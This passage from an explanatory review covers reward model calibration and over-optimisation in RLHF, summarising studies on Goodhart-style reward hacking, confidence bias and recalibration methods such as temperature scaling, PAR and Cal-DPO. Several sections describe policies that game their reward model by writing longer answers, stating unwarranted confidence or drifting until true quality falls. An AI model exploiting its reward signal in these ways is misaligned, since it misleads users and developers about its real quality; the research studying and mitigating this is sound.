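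The remaining reason is that the reward model scored the trained policy's answers inaccurately. To test whether the size of the scores or their order was at fault, Bai and colleagues recalculated the Elo scores using only which reply the reward model ranked higher. This made little difference, which suggests that overly wide gaps between scores were not the only problem. But the test is imperfect, because counting only which reply ranks higher can exaggerate a policy's lead even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. If every reply from one policy scored one point higher than its rival's, that policy would win every comparison, although the reward model predicts that people would prefer it only 73% of the time.

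Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration during training more directly, because they could check every answer against an answer key. The decision judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, with no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the judge. But the training was short, and the judge was not as well calibrated on harder problems. In a separate run on problems the policy usually failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

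### Fresh comparisons from newer policies

If a reward model fails on a new policy's answers, a developer can ask people to judge those answers. Bai and colleagues call their version of this iterated online training. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they used several versions of the policy at once to keep the data diverse.

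They hoped this would improve calibration at high scores, where the earlier data had few examples. The new replies did score higher but were also harder to tell apart. The final reward model was right on 74% of test pairs from the original model, 70% of pairs from best-of-n sampling and 67% of pairs from the online policies. As with high-scoring pairs in general, the lower accuracy does not by itself mean that calibration was worse.

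Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies, but those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore compared two policies trained only for helpfulness, with identical settings and the same number of comparisons. One used the 44,000 original comparisons, and the other used a mixture drawn equally from the original, best-of-n and online data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

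This is good evidence that comparisons of answers from a newer policy are more useful than the same number from an older policy, but it doesn't show that calibration was the reason. The new data could also have helped the reward model rank good answers more accurately, and Bai and colleagues think their crowdworkers probably got better at the task during the project.

### Over-optimisation

A policy is over-optimised when its reward keeps rising but its real quality stalls or falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Studying over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because each version of the policy needs new comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) avoided this cost by replacing the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled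 the training data for other reward models, called proxies, and then measured the true quality of policies optimised against those proxies.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data it learned from. Bai and colleagues had already observed that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. They explain that a small change in the policy raises the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but raises the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size.

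Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives the distance at which quality peaks:

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

With invented values of 0.9 for $a$ and 0.3 for $b$, the gold score peaks 2.2 points above its starting value at a KL divergence of 55, then falls back to its starting value at a KL divergence of 403. Whatever the constants, the whole gain disappears at $e$ times the distance where the score peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

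Gao and colleagues found that both constants change smoothly with the proxy's size, which makes the gold score predictable. Larger policies started out better and gained less from training, but they over-optimised by about the same amount as smaller ones. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve quality and to over-optimise. In that experiment, a KL penalty could limit how far the policy moved, but at a given divergence it raised the proxy score with no measurable gain in the gold score.

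Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Adding a correction for answer length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

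Calibration can make a reward model's scores predict quality more accurately without changing which answer it picks. Suppose that, across answers to a prompt, true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will have an average score of 2.5 but an average true quality of only 1.25, because selection favours answers with positive errors. Halving all the scores would correct this overestimate, but the reward model would still pick the same answer. Picking better from the same 16 answers would require a reward model with smaller errors.

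Training a policy is harder still, because the policy can move to answers on which the reward model's errors are larger or follow a different pattern. A correction fitted to the old answers then no longer guarantees even a correct forecast. More preference data should help, but it is unclear how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data without finding an explicit law for its effect. It also notes that earlier research often takes the reward model as given and does not examine how far a policy can safely move for a particular set of comparisons.

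### Which measures predict a policy's quality?

People usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, which is an unreliable guide to how well the resulting policy performs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models of similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. The strength of the correlation also depended on how accuracy was measured.

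*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared how well accuracy and several other reward model metrics predicted human preferences between the trained policies. Accuracy on human choices was the best predictor. Some measures of how well a reward model ranks whole language models, rather than single answers, had almost no correlation with those preferences. The study trained its policies with DPO, which does not use the size of a reward model's scores, so calibration was unlikely to affect the results.

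How much a reward model's accuracy can predict depends heavily on the training method. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned Llama model. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose on seven other tests. This is expected, since both the benchmark and best-of-n sampling mostly depend on ranking the right answer first.

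With PPO the relationship was much weaker. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies from the same Tülu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The worst reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that scored about the same, close to the 60.3 of a policy trained with DPO on the same preference data.

The match between the reward model and the policy mattered more. When the reward model started from Llama Instruct instead of a Tülu model, PPO results dropped sharply, even for some reward models with the highest benchmark scores. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Lowering the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not remove the effect of a mismatched starting model. A developer who picks the top reward model from a leaderboard may therefore get a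 worse policy than one who trains a reward model from the policy's own family.

*RewardBench 2* found that several of the reward models that worked well in PPO had been trained on their data more than once. Repeated passes can make a reward model overconfident, but they did not necessarily hurt the policy. Malik and colleagues did not measure whether these reward models were overconfident.

The benchmark also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. This tests calibration more closely than accuracy does, because it penalises strong preferences between equally good answers. Scores on these questions predicted best-of-16 results less well than scores on the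 whole benchmark, but none of the seven tests directly measured this ability.

A reward model's reasons for preferring an answer may matter as much as whether it picks the right one. A reward model that picks the right answer because that answer is longer will pass an accuracy test, but a policy trained with it can earn more reward by writing more. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy only weakly predicted the quality of the trained policies. A score that also measured whether the reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one benchmark, HelpSteer3.

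None of these studies isolates calibration. That would take two versions of one reward model that rank the answers to every prompt identically but differ in how well their score gaps match people's choices. The difference between their gaps would have to vary across prompts, since β can correct a uniform change of scale. Razin and colleagues came closest with their compressed version of ArmoRM, but they did not check either version against how often people chose each answer.

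Other papers note the same gap. Thies and colleagues found that calibration and accuracy usually go together in reward models, but left the effects of miscalibration on policies to future work. *DDO-RM* (2026) proposes a training method that uses the scores of several candidate answers to set a target probability for each. It argues that such a method is more vulnerable to poor calibration than one that uses only the order of two answers, and calls for tests that keep the reward model fixed while adding noise to its scores, rescaling them and distorting their calibration.

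## How can a reward model or its scores be recalibrated?

A developer can correct a reward model's scores after training, change how the reward model learns, or reshape the scores just before the policy learns from them. Some of these methods, including some called "calibration", don't make predicted probabilities match people's choices. Shrinking every score gap by the same factor affects the policy in the same way as raising β, so a method can improve on a search over β only if it changes the ranking of answers or the relative size of the gaps.

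### Rescaling the scores after training

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. The developer collects human choices on pairs that the reward model has not seen, divides every score gap by one number $T$, the temperature, and picks the $T$ with the best log score:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{T}\right)$$

An overconfident reward model needs a $T$ above 1. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the reward model was right on 58% of the pairs with a confidence of 0.6 and 70% of those with a confidence of 0.9. The best temperature is 2.5. It lowers the confidences to 0.54 and 0.71, the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.11 to 0.02, and the log score from 0.723 to 0.647. The ranking of the answers stays the same.

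Platt scaling fits a slope $a$ and an offset $b$, so the probability becomes $\sigma(a\Delta + b)$ for a score gap $\Delta$. With preference pairs, the offset should normally be zero, because swapping the two answers has to turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.3. Platt scaling then reduces to temperature scaling with $a = 1/T$. An offset makes sense only if position matters, for example if labellers favour the answer they read first.

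Isotonic regression assumes only that a wider gap never means a lower probability. It sorts the pairs by gap and merges neighbouring groups if accuracy falls as the gap widens. If three equal groups, from narrow to wide gaps, have accuracies of 58%, 54% and 70%, the fitted probabilities are 0.56, 0.56 and 0.70. This can correct a reward model whose small gaps are accurate but whose large gaps are too wide, which no single temperature can do. But it needs more labels than fitting a temperature does. On the 100 example pairs, it would return exactly 0.58 and 0.70 and so give an ECE of zero, even though each of those accuracies has a standard error of six or seven percentage points.

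Isotonic regression is also awkward to use in policy training. Training uses one score per answer, so for any three answers A, B and C, the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Dividing the gaps by a temperature preserves this property, but isotonic regression usually breaks it because it adjusts the gaps nonlinearly. A developer can avoid the problem by comparing every answer with the same reference answer. Temperature scaling produces usable scores, but it improves only the measured calibration. In training, it can at most shorten the search for a good β.

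A single curve also fails when different prompts need different corrections. In the earlier example of code and poems, the reward model had a confidence of 0.8 on both, but people agreed with it on 95% of the coding pairs and 65% of the poem pairs. Temperature scaling on the pooled pairs gives $T = 1$, which leaves the scores unchanged. Fitted separately, the temperatures are about 0.5 for code and 2.2 for poems. But separate fits need labels for every kind of prompt, and 100 poem pairs only narrow the temperature to between about 1.7 and 3.4 (one standard error either way).

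The right temperature also changes with the answers being scored. If every pair had the average confidence, a temperature of about 2 would correct the overconfidence of LeVine and colleagues' reward model on English summaries. The same temperature would leave the model overconfident by nearly six points on translated summaries. Policy training continually changes the answers, so a developer would have to keep collecting new labels and refitting the temperature during training.

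### Subtracting the effect of length

Many reward models give longer answers higher scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat this as an error that can be estimated and subtracted, so "calibration" in their title means the removal of a bias. They assume that a score is the sum of an unbiased score and a term that depends only on the answer's length. To estimate that term, they score a large batch of answers and work out the typical score at each length. The simple version averages the scores of answers with similar lengths. The main version, locally weighted regression, fits a straight line around each length, giving the most weight to answers of nearly the same length and less to outliers. With $\hat r(|A|)$ for the typical score at A's length, the corrected gap is

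$$\hat\Delta = \big[r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big] - \big[\hat r(|A|) - \hat r(|B|)\big]$$

Suppose a reward model gives answer A, which has 1,800 characters, a score of 3.0 and answer B, which has 600 characters, a score of 2.5. If answers of those lengths typically score 2.6 and 1.7, we would expect A to lead by 0.9 points based on length alone. Subtracting that from A's actual lead of 0.5 gives −0.4, so B ranks first after the correction.

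Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models with RewardBench. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on average when they combined the regression with a fixed penalty per character, and the few reward models that got worse lost at most about a point. The method needs no new labels, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

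The correction also improved policies trained with the scores. Huang and colleagues used two reward models to score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Compared with raw scores, corrected scores raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. This metric adjusts for length, so it favours a method that removes the effect of length. But the correction also reduced the drop in performance that DPO caused on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, where training with raw scores had lowered one Gemma policy's average from 63.7 to 55.3. A fixed penalty per character brought much of the same benefit.

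The method may produce better policies without improving the reward model's calibration. It assumes that answers of every length are equally good on average, but a longer answer may be better because it explains more. People's choices also favour length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research in which the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in open datasets. A reward model calibrated to those choices would keep a mild preference for length, so removing that preference entirely could make the predicted probabilities worse.

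### Changing the labels or the training pairs

Soft labels address the cause of overconfidence more directly. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer A, the developer can train on that share instead of the majority's choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\,\log \sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

The loss is lowest when the reward gap $\Delta$ equals $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer A. If three out of four prefer A, that gap is 1.1. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this loss is the true log-likelihood of the votes under the Bradley–Terry model. This method requires several votes per pair, and if all four annotators agree, it still sets no limit on the gap. Label smoothing limits the gap by training every pair towards the same softened target. A target of 0.9 limits it to 2.2, but treats close calls and clear cases alike.

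Margins use information about the strength of each preference. A common version subtracts a margin $m$ from the score gap $\Delta$ in the loss, $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$, with a larger $m$ for stronger preferences. This pushes the scores further apart when preferences are clear, but it worsens calibration. If people split 73 to 27 and every choice carries a margin of 1, the best-fitting gap is 1.64 instead of 1, which implies a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.73. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, adding a margin to a Bradley–Terry baseline raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on role-play conversations from 73.8% to 75.3%.

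A developer can also keep the labels and change how much each pair counts. The MORE method reweights whole datasets, while *Patterning in Practice* reweights single pairs. It trains a reward model, then makes many small random changes to its parameters. If a pair's loss tends to rise and fall with the loss on a benchmark across these changes, giving that pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. The method estimates this effect for every training pair, solves for the weights that should produce a chosen change in the benchmark losses, and retrains the reward model with those weights.

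Wang, Donoway and Murfet accepted worse results on the easy part of RM-Bench, where style favours the right answer, to improve results on the hard part, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard part and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy part. Overall accuracy barely changed. RewardBench 2 is a fairer test because the weights came from RM-Bench's own losses, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 points. These accuracy results show that the reward model relied less on style, but not that its calibration or the resulting policy improved.

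### Predicting a distribution instead of a score

The ordinal reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. It takes these from the language model's own probabilities for the nine digits, so it needs no new output layer. The probability that A beats B is the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

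$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_A(s) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p_B(t)$$

Suppose answer A scores 7 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4, while answer B is equally likely to score 6 or 4. A's 7 always wins and its 5 wins half the time, so A beats B with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The formula counts a tie as a loss for both answers. Two answers with the same uniform score distribution would each beat the other with probability 0.44 instead of 0.5, so a developer who wants calibrated probabilities has to split the probability of a tie between them.

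Scores can no longer grow without limit, because the average rating stays between 1 and 9. Confidence can still reach 100%, though, since the loss keeps pushing preferred answers towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. The refined version therefore adds labels for absolute quality, training bad answers towards ratings of 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. This version's ECE fell to 0.052, measured on quality levels rather than pairs. In the role-play test, where each prompt had between five and ten answers, the answer it scored highest was a good one 55.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. That suggests it would help best-of-n sampling, but the main experiments do not use it to train a policy.

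Hong and colleagues put a distribution on the preference probability. Their reward model reads several example comparisons in its prompt and infers from them which kind of answer to prefer. For each answer it produces a utility and an amount of evidence. The logistic function converts the difference in utility into the predicted probability $\mu$, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the evidence determines how tightly a Beta distribution (a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) is concentrated around $\mu$. The loss rewards a high probability for the recorded choice, and a KL term with weight $\lambda$ penalizes moving away from a uniform distribution, in which every probability is equally likely.

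They prove that this loss has a single minimum for each pair, with

$$\mu^* = \frac{1 + 1/\lambda}{2 + 1/\lambda}$$

The formula counts the recorded choice as $1/\lambda$ votes and adds one imaginary vote for each answer. The best probability for the chosen answer is 0.75 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and 0.92 when $\lambda$ is 0.1, which corresponds to a gap of 2.4 between the two answers' scores. The main version divides $\lambda$ by the number of example comparisons, so with eight examples the 0.92 rises to 0.99. These limits keep probabilities away from 0 and 1, but they depend on the developer's settings, not on how much people disagree. The theorem also treats each pair separately, whereas a real network has to fit all its pairs at once.

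Hong and colleagues calculated ECE by reversing a share of the example comparisons and checking whether the same share of the reward model's choices reversed. With 32 examples from a safety dataset, the error was 0.25 without the KL term and 0.10 with it. The term therefore makes the reward model follow mixed examples more closely, but this ECE doesn't measure how well the model matches the frequency of people's choices.

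They also ran a small policy test, training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO. The policy solved 53.8% of the problems in MATH500 when trained with their reward model at a $\lambda$ of 0.1, 51.4% with a Bradley–Terry reward model and 50.4% with an exact answer checker. With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about two points. At a $\lambda$ of 0.5, which holds probabilities further from the extremes, the policy solved only 50.2%. The two reward models also started from different language models, and the reward was the utility multiplied by a function of the evidence, so the test doesn't show that moderate probabilities made the difference.

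### Reward models that vote

Halpern and colleagues train an ensemble for pairwise calibration, so that its reward models' weighted votes split as annotators do.

Their theorem on size states that an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ requires a number of reward models that grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. A sampling argument shows why. Imagine drawing $k$ annotators at random and giving each a reward model that copies their choices perfectly. On a pair where a share $p$ of the population prefers A, the share of votes for A has an average squared error of

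$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

Since this holds on average over random draws, at least one set of $k$ reward models must do at least as well. With 25 models, the squared error is at most 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points, regardless of the number of annotators or prompts. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

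In practice, the method builds the ensemble one reward model at a time. The first model learns from soft labels. Each later one learns from the difference between the annotators' vote shares and the current ensemble's, and the method recalculates all the weights after each addition. In the experiments, eight reward models were trained from Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets. In many cases, two to four were enough to beat the best possible single voter, and the gains tapered off at around six.

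The comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because a single voter can only predict 0 or 1, so its squared error on a 70–30 pair is at least 0.09. One ordinary reward model trained on soft labels could in principle predict 0.7 and have no error. The ensemble adds distinct points of view, each of which could be used to train its own policy. Halpern and colleagues showed a better match to vote shares but did not test any policies. As a stand-in for policy training, they checked that their reward models ranked 100 answers to the same prompt differently.

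### From scores to percentiles

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and transform its scores as the policy trains. *InfAlign* replaces each score with its percentile among the scores of the reference model's answers, counting ties as half, and then applies a function suited to how people will use the policy.

For example, a reference model might have four equally likely answers to a prompt, with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 10. Each answer's tie with itself counts as half, so their percentiles are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If users will see one answer, the percentile $u$ can serve as the reward. For best-of-4 sampling, *InfAlign* recommends a reward of $e^{10u}$. The table shows the optimal policy for each reward, with β set so that both policies give the highest-scoring answer the same probability.

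| Score | Percentile | Policy's share with reward $u$ | Policy's share with reward $e^{10u}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.875 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.625 | 24% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.375 | 9% | 11% |
| 0 | 0.125 | 3% | 11% |

With either policy, four attempts have a 98% chance of including the best answer. The policy trained on $e^{10u}$ does this with a KL divergence of 0.34 from the reference model instead of 0.44, because none of its drift goes toward sorting out the weaker answers, which best-of-4 sampling would discard anyway. This policy is worse for a user who sees only one answer, because the average percentile of its answers is 0.70 instead of 0.75.

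*InfAlign* tested this with PPO and a PaLM 2 policy, estimating the percentiles from 100 reference answers per prompt. Plain percentiles gave a better trade-off between win rate and drift than competing methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and matched them on summaries. The exponential reward beat the best alternative's best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries. A reversed version, which focuses on the policy's worst answers, raised win rates by up to 5% when an attacker could pick the most harmful of several replies. These comparisons were scored by a larger reward model, whose preferences matched human labels only about 77% of the time.

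These improvements in the policy do not come from calibrated preference probabilities. Any change to the scores that preserves their order on each prompt leaves the percentiles the same, so temperature scaling would make no difference. Using percentiles solves the problem of prompts with different scales, but it also discards the information that calibration is meant to provide, since answers with scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would get the same four percentiles as those in the table.

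### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Preference as Reward (PAR), from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, keeps some of that information. It compares the policy's answer $y$ with $M$ answers from the reference model and uses the average Bradley–Terry probability as the reward:

$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_m)\big)$$

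Under PAR, if the reference answer scores 1, then answers that score 1, 3 and 5 receive rewards of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The first two points of improvement add almost four times as much reward as the next two. PAR therefore reduces the excess reward that raw scores give to easy wins, while answers with nearly equal scores still receive nearly equal rewards. Unlike percentiles, PAR depends on calibration. If the reward model doubles every gap between scores, an answer that should receive 0.73 receives 0.88, and the reward levels off too early.

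Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback with PPO. After one pass through the data, they used a language model to judge each policy against the fine-tuned model it started from.

| Reward used in PPO | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% |
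| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The raw-score policy had collapsed, so the gap between 0.1% and 70.8% mostly shows that PAR prevented a failure. Other remedies may have prevented it too, since raising the KL penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate in the same experiments. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, PAR kept PPO stable for two Gemma models and a Llama model that otherwise deteriorated, but made little difference for a Qwen model that trained well without it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best version of a policy saved during training. Its main advantage is giving developers more time to stop training before quality falls.

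The ceiling probably works by making training more stable. It barely limits the optimal policy, because a reward between 0 and 1 can change the odds between two answers by a factor of up to $e^{1/\beta}$, which is $e^{200}$ at the β of 0.005 used here. Fu and colleagues attribute the benefit to PPO's value function, which predicts very large rewards poorly, and they found a smaller effect with GRPO, which has no value function. They also report that the reward model's predicted preference for the policy's answers agreed well with the judge's win rate until over-optimisation began, so PAR's rewards had their intended meaning only early in training.

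### Fixing the scale of DPO's implicit reward

DPO has no separate scores to correct, but its implicit reward also has a scale problem. The loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even while the policy becomes less likely to write either. If the preferred answer becomes ten times less likely than under the reference model and the rejected one a thousand times less likely, the loss is the same as if the preferred answer had become ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in training, where the implicit reward of preferred answers dropped below zero.

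Their method adds two squared terms that give each answer a target of its own. With $h(y) = \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big) + \Big(h(y_w) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(h(y_l) + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The targets correspond to rewards of ½ for the preferred answer and −½ for the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the preferred answer should become $e^5$, or about 150, times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one 150 times less likely. "Calibrated" here means that the implicit reward has the right scale. Every pair gets the same target gap of 1, which implies a 0.73 probability of choosing the preferred answer, whether people were unanimous or almost evenly split.

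Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback with both methods.

| Benchmark | Before | DPO | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 3.2 | 10.5 | 21.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 28.1 | 21.8 | 34.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 58.3 | 61.3 | 63.2 |

Cal-DPO improved the model's performance in mathematics, whereas DPO worsened it. This fits Xiao and colleagues' explanation, because the preferred answer in mathematics is often the correct one, and a policy that becomes less likely to write it loses ability. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's data. GPT-4 preferred its replies to the dataset's preferred replies 64.6% of the time after training with Cal-DPO, compared with 59.4% after DPO. The policy clearly improved, but these results don't measure whether its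 implied preference probabilities came closer to people's choices. Xiao and colleagues used only fixed datasets and leave open whether the same targets would help a policy that learns from its own new answers.

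## Does preference training distort the model's own confidence?

Unlike a reward model's preference probability, a policy's confidence is about whether an answer is correct, so its expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with how often the policy is right. Researchers measure a policy's confidence by asking it to state a number, reading the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D on a multiple-choice question, or sampling many answers and counting how many agree. Training can change one of these measures without changing the others.

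Even a calibrated reward model can make a policy overconfident. Suppose the reference model gives one answer to a factual question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and on questions like this the more common answer is right 60% of the time. The reward model scores that answer 0.5 points higher, which correctly predicts that 62% of people prefer it. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^5$, or about 148, and gives it 99.6% of the time, though it is still right on only 60% of such questions. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the policy puts nearly all its probability on one letter.

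The reward model can also affect the confidence a policy expresses. If the reward model scores answers higher when they sound certain, the policy can get more reward by sounding certain, whether or not its answers are right.

### The reward for sounding certain

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias with pairs of answers from RewardBench. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. They chose high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores at random from 0 to 3. In two of the tests, the answers were identical apart from this line. The table gives the results for a Llama 3 8B reward model before and after a correction they call calibrated reward modelling.

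| Comparison | Share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence stated | Ranks the better answer first | 83% | 82% |
| Better answer with low confidence, worse answer with high | Ranks the better answer first | 48% | 69% |
| Better answer with high or low confidence | Favours high | 97% | 64% |
| Worse answer with high or low confidence | Favours high | 94% | 38% |

Before the correction, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, almost regardless of their quality, and adding one line reduced its accuracy to chance. ArmoRM and a policy trained with DPO had the same bias. Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence statements, so the test depends on how reward models generalise to unfamiliar text.

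Ordinary hedging produces a similar effect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, on answers that began with either "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" or "The answer is". All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

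Neither paper asked people to judge the same pairs, so it is unclear whether the bias toward confident replies is a calibration error in the reward model. If the labellers liked confident replies, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers may have, calibrating the reward model better to their choices would not remove the bias.

Fein and colleagues remove the bias from the reward model's internal activations instead. They average the final-layer activations for hedged answers, subtract the average for direct ones, and treat the difference as a direction $p$ of unit length that represents hedging. Before computing a score from an activation $h$, they subtract its component along that direction:

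$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this correction reduced the penalty on hedging in all five models and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. A similar correction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence was less reliable. It raised the correlation between the favoured label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one 8-billion-parameter reward model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, probably because the correction also removed useful information about correctness. Fein and colleagues did not train policies with the corrected scores.

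### Two changes to PPO

Leng and colleagues did train policies, with two different remedies. PPO-M changes the reward model. It takes an existing reward model and continues training on answers with confidence statements attached. With $y^{+}$ for an answer that states high confidence and $y^{-}$ for the same answer with low confidence, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w^{+})-r(x,y_w^{-})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_l^{-})-r(x,y_l^{+})\big)$$

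PPO-M trains the reward model to favour high confidence on the preferred answer and low confidence on the rejected one. This requires no answer key, but it uses preference as a substitute for correctness. If both answers are wrong, the reward model still learns to favour high confidence on the preferred one.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer as $\hat r$, and compares that score with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward is

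$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 1.2 with a stated confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 with a stated confidence of 0.1.

This formula penalises confident bad answers, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in $s$, so the best policy states full confidence whenever it expects an above-average score and zero confidence whenever it expects a below-average one. The running average also pools scores from different prompts, although the Bradley–Terry loss does not make those scores comparable. The policy will therefore learn to state low confidence on a prompt where every answer scores low, even if the answers are correct.

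Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested them on six datasets, asking for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. The table averages their results over the 12 combinations of dataset and prompt.

| Training | Llama ECE | Llama accuracy | Mistral ECE | Mistral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.387 | 54.9% | 0.369 | 58.5% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.355 | 59.2% | 0.369 | 59.5% |
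| PPO with prompts that ask for confidence | 0.403 | 58.8% | 0.373 | 59.6% |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 60.2% | 0.299 | 59.6% |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 59.7% | 0.324 | 59.7% |

Both remedies lowered the ECE without reducing average accuracy. They also had little effect on general quality. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, Llama scored 14.6 with ordinary PPO, 14.1 with PPO-M and 13.7 with PPO-C. Mistral scored 10.5, 9.9 and 11.4.

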